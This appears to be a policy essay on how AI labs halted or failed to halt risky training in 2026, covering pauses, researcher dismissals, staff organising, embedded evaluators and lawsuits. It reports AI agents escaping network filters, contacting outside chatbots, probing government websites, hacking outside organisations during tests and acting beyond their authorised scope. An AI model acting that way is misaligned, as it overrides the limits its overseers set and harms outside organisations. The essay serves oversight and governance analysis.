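On 20 September an agent in a training run got past OpenAI's network filters and contacted an outside chatbot, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI stopped that run. By 25 September it had announced a pause in all other training, testing and use of its most capable models that involved tools. The Associated Press linked this pause to earlier incidents in which agents probed US government websites. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards.

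Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data* reports that days later the company dropped the launch of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, citing safety concerns. Reuters, relaying The Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

In September an agent again reached the internet from a system meant to prevent it. The technical failure was broadly similar to those in May and July, but the organisational cause looks different. OpenAI had by then required monitoring for this kind of training. It also responded much faster, widening the pause within five days, whereas the earlier tests continued until 19 July, apart from a short break, after agents first reached the internet on 26 May. GPT-6.1 Astra had a similar fault to the model in the first pause, but this time OpenAI found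 it before release.

There may have been many more cases. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, and NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports the state's claim that the company admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Nobody can judge from this number whether the August changes worked unless OpenAI publishes the date of each case and how many tests it ran. Closer monitoring would also turn up more incidents, just as a more trusted hotline receives more reports.

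### Anthropic's test incidents

In the weeks after the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had hacked real systems during tests. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reported that three Anthropic models were involved and that the misconfigured tests dated back to April.

Anthropic then halted outside hacking tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In September, Reuters reported that Anthropic had disclosed a fourth hacking incident. The incident may have happened before the pause, so it isn't evidence that the pause failed.

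Anthropic's incidents had a loosely similar technical cause to OpenAI's. In both cases, tests that should have been contained affected outside organisations. But Anthropic blamed mistakes in setting up the tests, while OpenAI's agents exploited unknown software flaws. Anthropic's problem should be easier to fix, although the tests had been running for months before the company disclosed it.

| Halt | What prompted it | Who ordered it | Condition for restart |
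|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's long-task model, before late July | Unauthorised actions during internal use | Unclear | New tests, training, monitoring and user controls |
| OpenAI's hacking test, 19–20 July | An automated alert | Incident responders began it | Test remained blocked; other work needed individual review |
| OpenAI's reinforcement learning, August | The breach and Astra's abilities | Unclear | Stronger isolation and monitoring |
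| OpenAI's most capable models using tools, September | An agent reaching the internet, or earlier probing of government sites | Unclear | OpenAI's confidence in additional safeguards |
| Release of GPT-6.1 Astra, September | Results of internal tests | Unclear | Unclear |
| Anthropic's hacking tests and riskier training, summer | Breaches of outside organisations | Unclear | Unclear |

OpenAI did not mention a report through its hotline or its Compliance team when it explained the July and August halts. Perhaps nobody made one, or the company kept it confidential. There is no public evidence that a formal employee channel caused any of these halts.

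### The dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, the non-profit that investigated the Hugging Face breach with help from Redwood Research. Wang had helped run OpenAI's programme for making formal safety arguments. Balesni was seeking an agreement among AI companies to keep their models' reasoning readable.

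The dismissals resulted from a leak inquiry. On 1 September The Information reported that Astra used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its reasoning. The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that security staff questioned the three and asked them to unlock their personal phones. The company suspected them of leaking model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood, who had campaigned against less readable models. Some of them had used disappearing messages with him. A week later, OpenAI dismissed all three in simultaneous meetings.

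Korbak was told that he had dealt with a third party through unapproved channels. Balesni said he had heard that he talked too much to outside safety groups. He had shared his proposal with Greenblatt, but said he had first removed company secrets and gotten permission to discuss it. OpenAI told Wang that she had repeatedly opened an executive's email. She replied that she'd had access for recruiting and had asked the company to remove it. She said she had opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it within minutes. Greenblatt and the three researchers all deny leaking confidential information.

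The researchers wrote to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, its Safety Advisory Group and its Mission Advisory Council. In their letter, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, asked the company to:

- keep its promise to bring in outside assessors;
- avoid developments that make its models harder to monitor; and
- set clear rules for working with outside safety groups.

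They warned that colleagues could no longer tell what conduct was acceptable. Policies for the Hugging Face investigation were developing while Korbak worked on it, so he may have broken a rule that was unclear at the time.

OpenAI responded on 9 October in a statement that Financial Express reproduced. The company said that the researchers had broken clear policies on sensitive information, that it had found a breach of trust that went beyond what their letter described, and that it had never fired anyone for raising concerns. It also said that it agreed that models must stay monitorable and that it was still arranging outside assessments. Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) noted that the company did not give a more specific reason for the firings.

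KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* quotes an internal memo in which an unnamed research leader "strongly" agreed with the letter's recommendations. OpenAI told reporters that each of the three fired employees had broken its policies more than once. Neither KJZZ nor The Wall Street Journal mentions a reply from the three bodies that received the letter.

The public evidence doesn't settle whether this was retaliation. The researchers received no written explanation of what they had mishandled, and OpenAI said that using Signal, the messaging app, was not the only reason and that Wang's access to the inbox was not itself the problem. These gaps make the company's account hard to assess, but a company may have a real leak and good reasons not to publish the evidence. Korbak's job also included communicating with METR, which makes it unusually hard to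 separate his safety work from the alleged misconduct.

Even if OpenAI was right, the dismissals could create what the US nuclear regulator calls a chilled work environment. Korbak said that former colleagues told him they were afraid to raise concerns or talk to outsiders. He has an interest in the dispute, so an independent, anonymous staff survey would be much better evidence. In its lawsuit, California also accuses OpenAI of discouraging employees from speaking up about safety, but no court has tested the claim.

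A board like Millstone's, which reviewed punishments before they took effect, would have let OpenAI test its evidence and prepare a clear explanation. The directors on OpenAI's safety committee could have received the result of the review without the company publishing any secrets.

The commentary *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch et al., 2026) cites the dismissals as evidence that voluntary oversight fails because a company can decide what outsiders learn. Koch helps AI whistleblowers and is hardly neutral, but the argument doesn't depend on the researchers being innocent. Outsiders cannot check OpenAI's account, even if it is correct.

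### Letters and organised staff

AI workers were meanwhile seeking influence outside the official channels. In July, after the Hugging Face breach, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter calling for slower development so that safety work could catch up. According to Korbak and colleagues, 394 of the signatories worked at OpenAI, and Wang had coined the term "pacing".

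A letter like this protects its signatories because there are many of them, and it shows executives that staff they need support caution. OpenAI used the same word in announcing its August pause, and the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed pacing in September, though the breach and Astra's test results also pushed them in that direction. A letter is a poor substitute for a right to stop work, because nobody can collect a thousand signatures while a dangerous test is running, and executives can agree with its general aim without stopping any specific work.

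The Coalition of Concerned AI Staff is more permanent. Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, announced it in September, and The Irish Times reports that it aims to help workers jointly hold companies to their safety commitments. An organisation can keep track of promises after news coverage ends and may notice the same problem at several companies. Its members still have no right to inspect or halt a training run. Members who compare details across companies may also face the accusation that ended the three researchers' careers at OpenAI.

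Some supporters want to go further and form a union. According to the blog Astral Codex Ten, American labour law protects two or more employees who act together over working conditions, even without a formal union, as it protected the machinists who left their freezing workshop in the *Washington Aluminum* case. Top researchers would also be hard to replace, so a small group might win concessions by threatening to leave.

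The blog's most original argument is that staff at rival companies could agree to refuse the same work. Executives who agree among themselves to slow down could face antitrust action. But if OpenAI's staff refused to build a model whose reasoning people couldn't monitor, and Anthropic's staff promised to refuse too, neither company could claim that it had to go ahead because the other would.

The blog concedes that such a deal might be only borderline legal, and that Meta or a Chinese company could build the model anyway. The law protects strikes over working conditions much better than strikes over risks to the public. Demands about whistleblower protection or safety staffing might qualify, but a general fear of catastrophe probably wouldn't. Employers may also permanently replace some strikers. The evidence that unionised coal mines have fewer deaths doesn't readily apply to AI developers,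 since miners were protecting themselves from hazards in their own workplace.

A strike also has a practical weakness that a stop-work right doesn't, because it withdraws people and a training run can continue without them for some time. To stop the run, somebody with access to the computers would have to be willing and allowed to switch it off.

### Public resignations

On 8 September Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and warned publicly that AI companies were "gambling with our lives". He later said that METR's report on Hugging Face had shocked him shortly before he decided to leave. Other researchers at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind then spoke out under their own names, and some staff urged executives to pause development.

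Within days of Coxon's resignation, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a long essay calling for slower progress, and Sam Altman of OpenAI quickly agreed. Members of Congress demanded investigations and regulation. The timing suggests that the resignation had some influence, though employees had been making the same arguments in private since at least July.

Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast on AI risk, thinks public objections work partly because companies fear losing staff who decide their employer is in the wrong. He also argues that this pressure can work faster than legislation. It seems to have moved executives more quickly than most of the formal complaints discussed here. But an employee can resign only once, and the company then loses someone who might have noticed the next problem. Coxon objected to the direction of the whole industry, and no published account links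 his departure to a halt of a particular run.

People who stay face a different difficulty. Astral Codex Ten warns that if they complain internally and later go to the authorities or the press, the company can easily guess who it was. It recommends first getting legal advice from Psst, a non-profit that helps technology workers. That may protect the employee, but it makes the internal channel less likely to receive the warning first.

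### Embedded assessors

Amodei also promised to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic with "employee-like access", and Altman pledged on 12 September that OpenAI would do the same. These evaluators could in principle catch problems that employees miss or are afraid to report.

METR's investigation of the Hugging Face breach was an early trial. Its team worked in OpenAI's offices for six days. The Wall Street Journal reports that OpenAI's head of safety research, Mia Glaese, wanted to keep the company's intellectual property out of sight, while Korbak worried that METR would see too little. METR's report showed the public how large the attack had been and added to the alarm that led to the September promises.

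Anthropic's later agreement gives METR staff office space, computers and access to internal tools. Anthropic employees should share information with them, except in certain categories such as model design. The Wall Street Journal reports that Anthropic considered these categories especially likely to leak. Leaks are a reasonable commercial concern, but a model's design can determine whether anyone can monitor it, so METR may be unable to examine one of the questions that most worried the dismissed researchers.

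OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes the organisations' access to models, training data, code, monitoring systems and some staff. The details below come mainly from Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether anyone would detect it | Six people for four months |
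| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than the survey METR proposed |
| Transluce | The quality of tests carried out late in training | Six weeks; can't publish results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

The work could be valuable. Apollo will look for hidden misbehaviour that ordinary tests might miss, and METR can choose its own priorities within the run it examines. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence from its reports but can't suppress a finding just because it is unfavourable. However, thezvi points out that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, so they might all miss a skipped test.

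The rules on how Apollo can talk to OpenAI employees matter most for reporting. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* says Apollo can speak freely only to people OpenAI has authorised, although it can suggest names. WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* says that if anyone else approaches Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. An engineer who distrusts the company therefore can't privately tell Apollo about a missing test.

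Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can verify it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. The confirmation requirement reduces the risk of publishing gossip or a misunderstanding, but it gives OpenAI considerable control over testimony about its own conduct.

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, noted that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She thinks interviews help outsiders find what they have overlooked. Korbak accused OpenAI of quietly retreating from Altman's promise. The company replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of assessment, that assessors can ask to meet more employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

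OpenAI's assessors have more technical access than most outsiders get, but much less freedom to hear from employees than Millstone's overseer had. The published terms let them examine and report but do not mention any power to halt a run.

### Orders from outside

California's lawsuit could give a court some power over how OpenAI tests its models. Mint's *Trouble mounts for OpenAI* reports that the state wants penalties and an order requiring safe testing and development. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes a statement in which the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the Hugging Face attack the predictable result of a culture that put growth ahead of safety. OpenAI responded that the state was singling it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified. A court could examine the company's unpublished records,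 including any that show who knew about the early warnings, but the case won't help stop a dangerous run while it is pending.

Anthropic has circulated a draft federal law with a faster procedure but a demanding test. According to Wiblin, the Commerce Secretary would have to persuade a federal court in Washington that a model posed an imminent risk and that no milder measure would work. An order to halt training would expire after 45 days unless the government proved its case again.

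Wiblin understands why Anthropic might not trust the current administration with broader powers, since some officials have been hostile to the company. But he objects to relying on one official and one court. The requirement of imminence is also a problem, and the Chemical Safety Board criticised the same condition in the offshore stop-work rule. A judge might not have seen agents passing messages to one another in May as an imminent catastrophe, just as OpenAI's staff did not see them as a reason to stop the test in June.

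Anthropic has promised to rewrite the parts of the draft that would override state laws. According to Wiblin, it has so far offered to let states set standards for evaluators and regulate kill switches, but not to let them halt training themselves.
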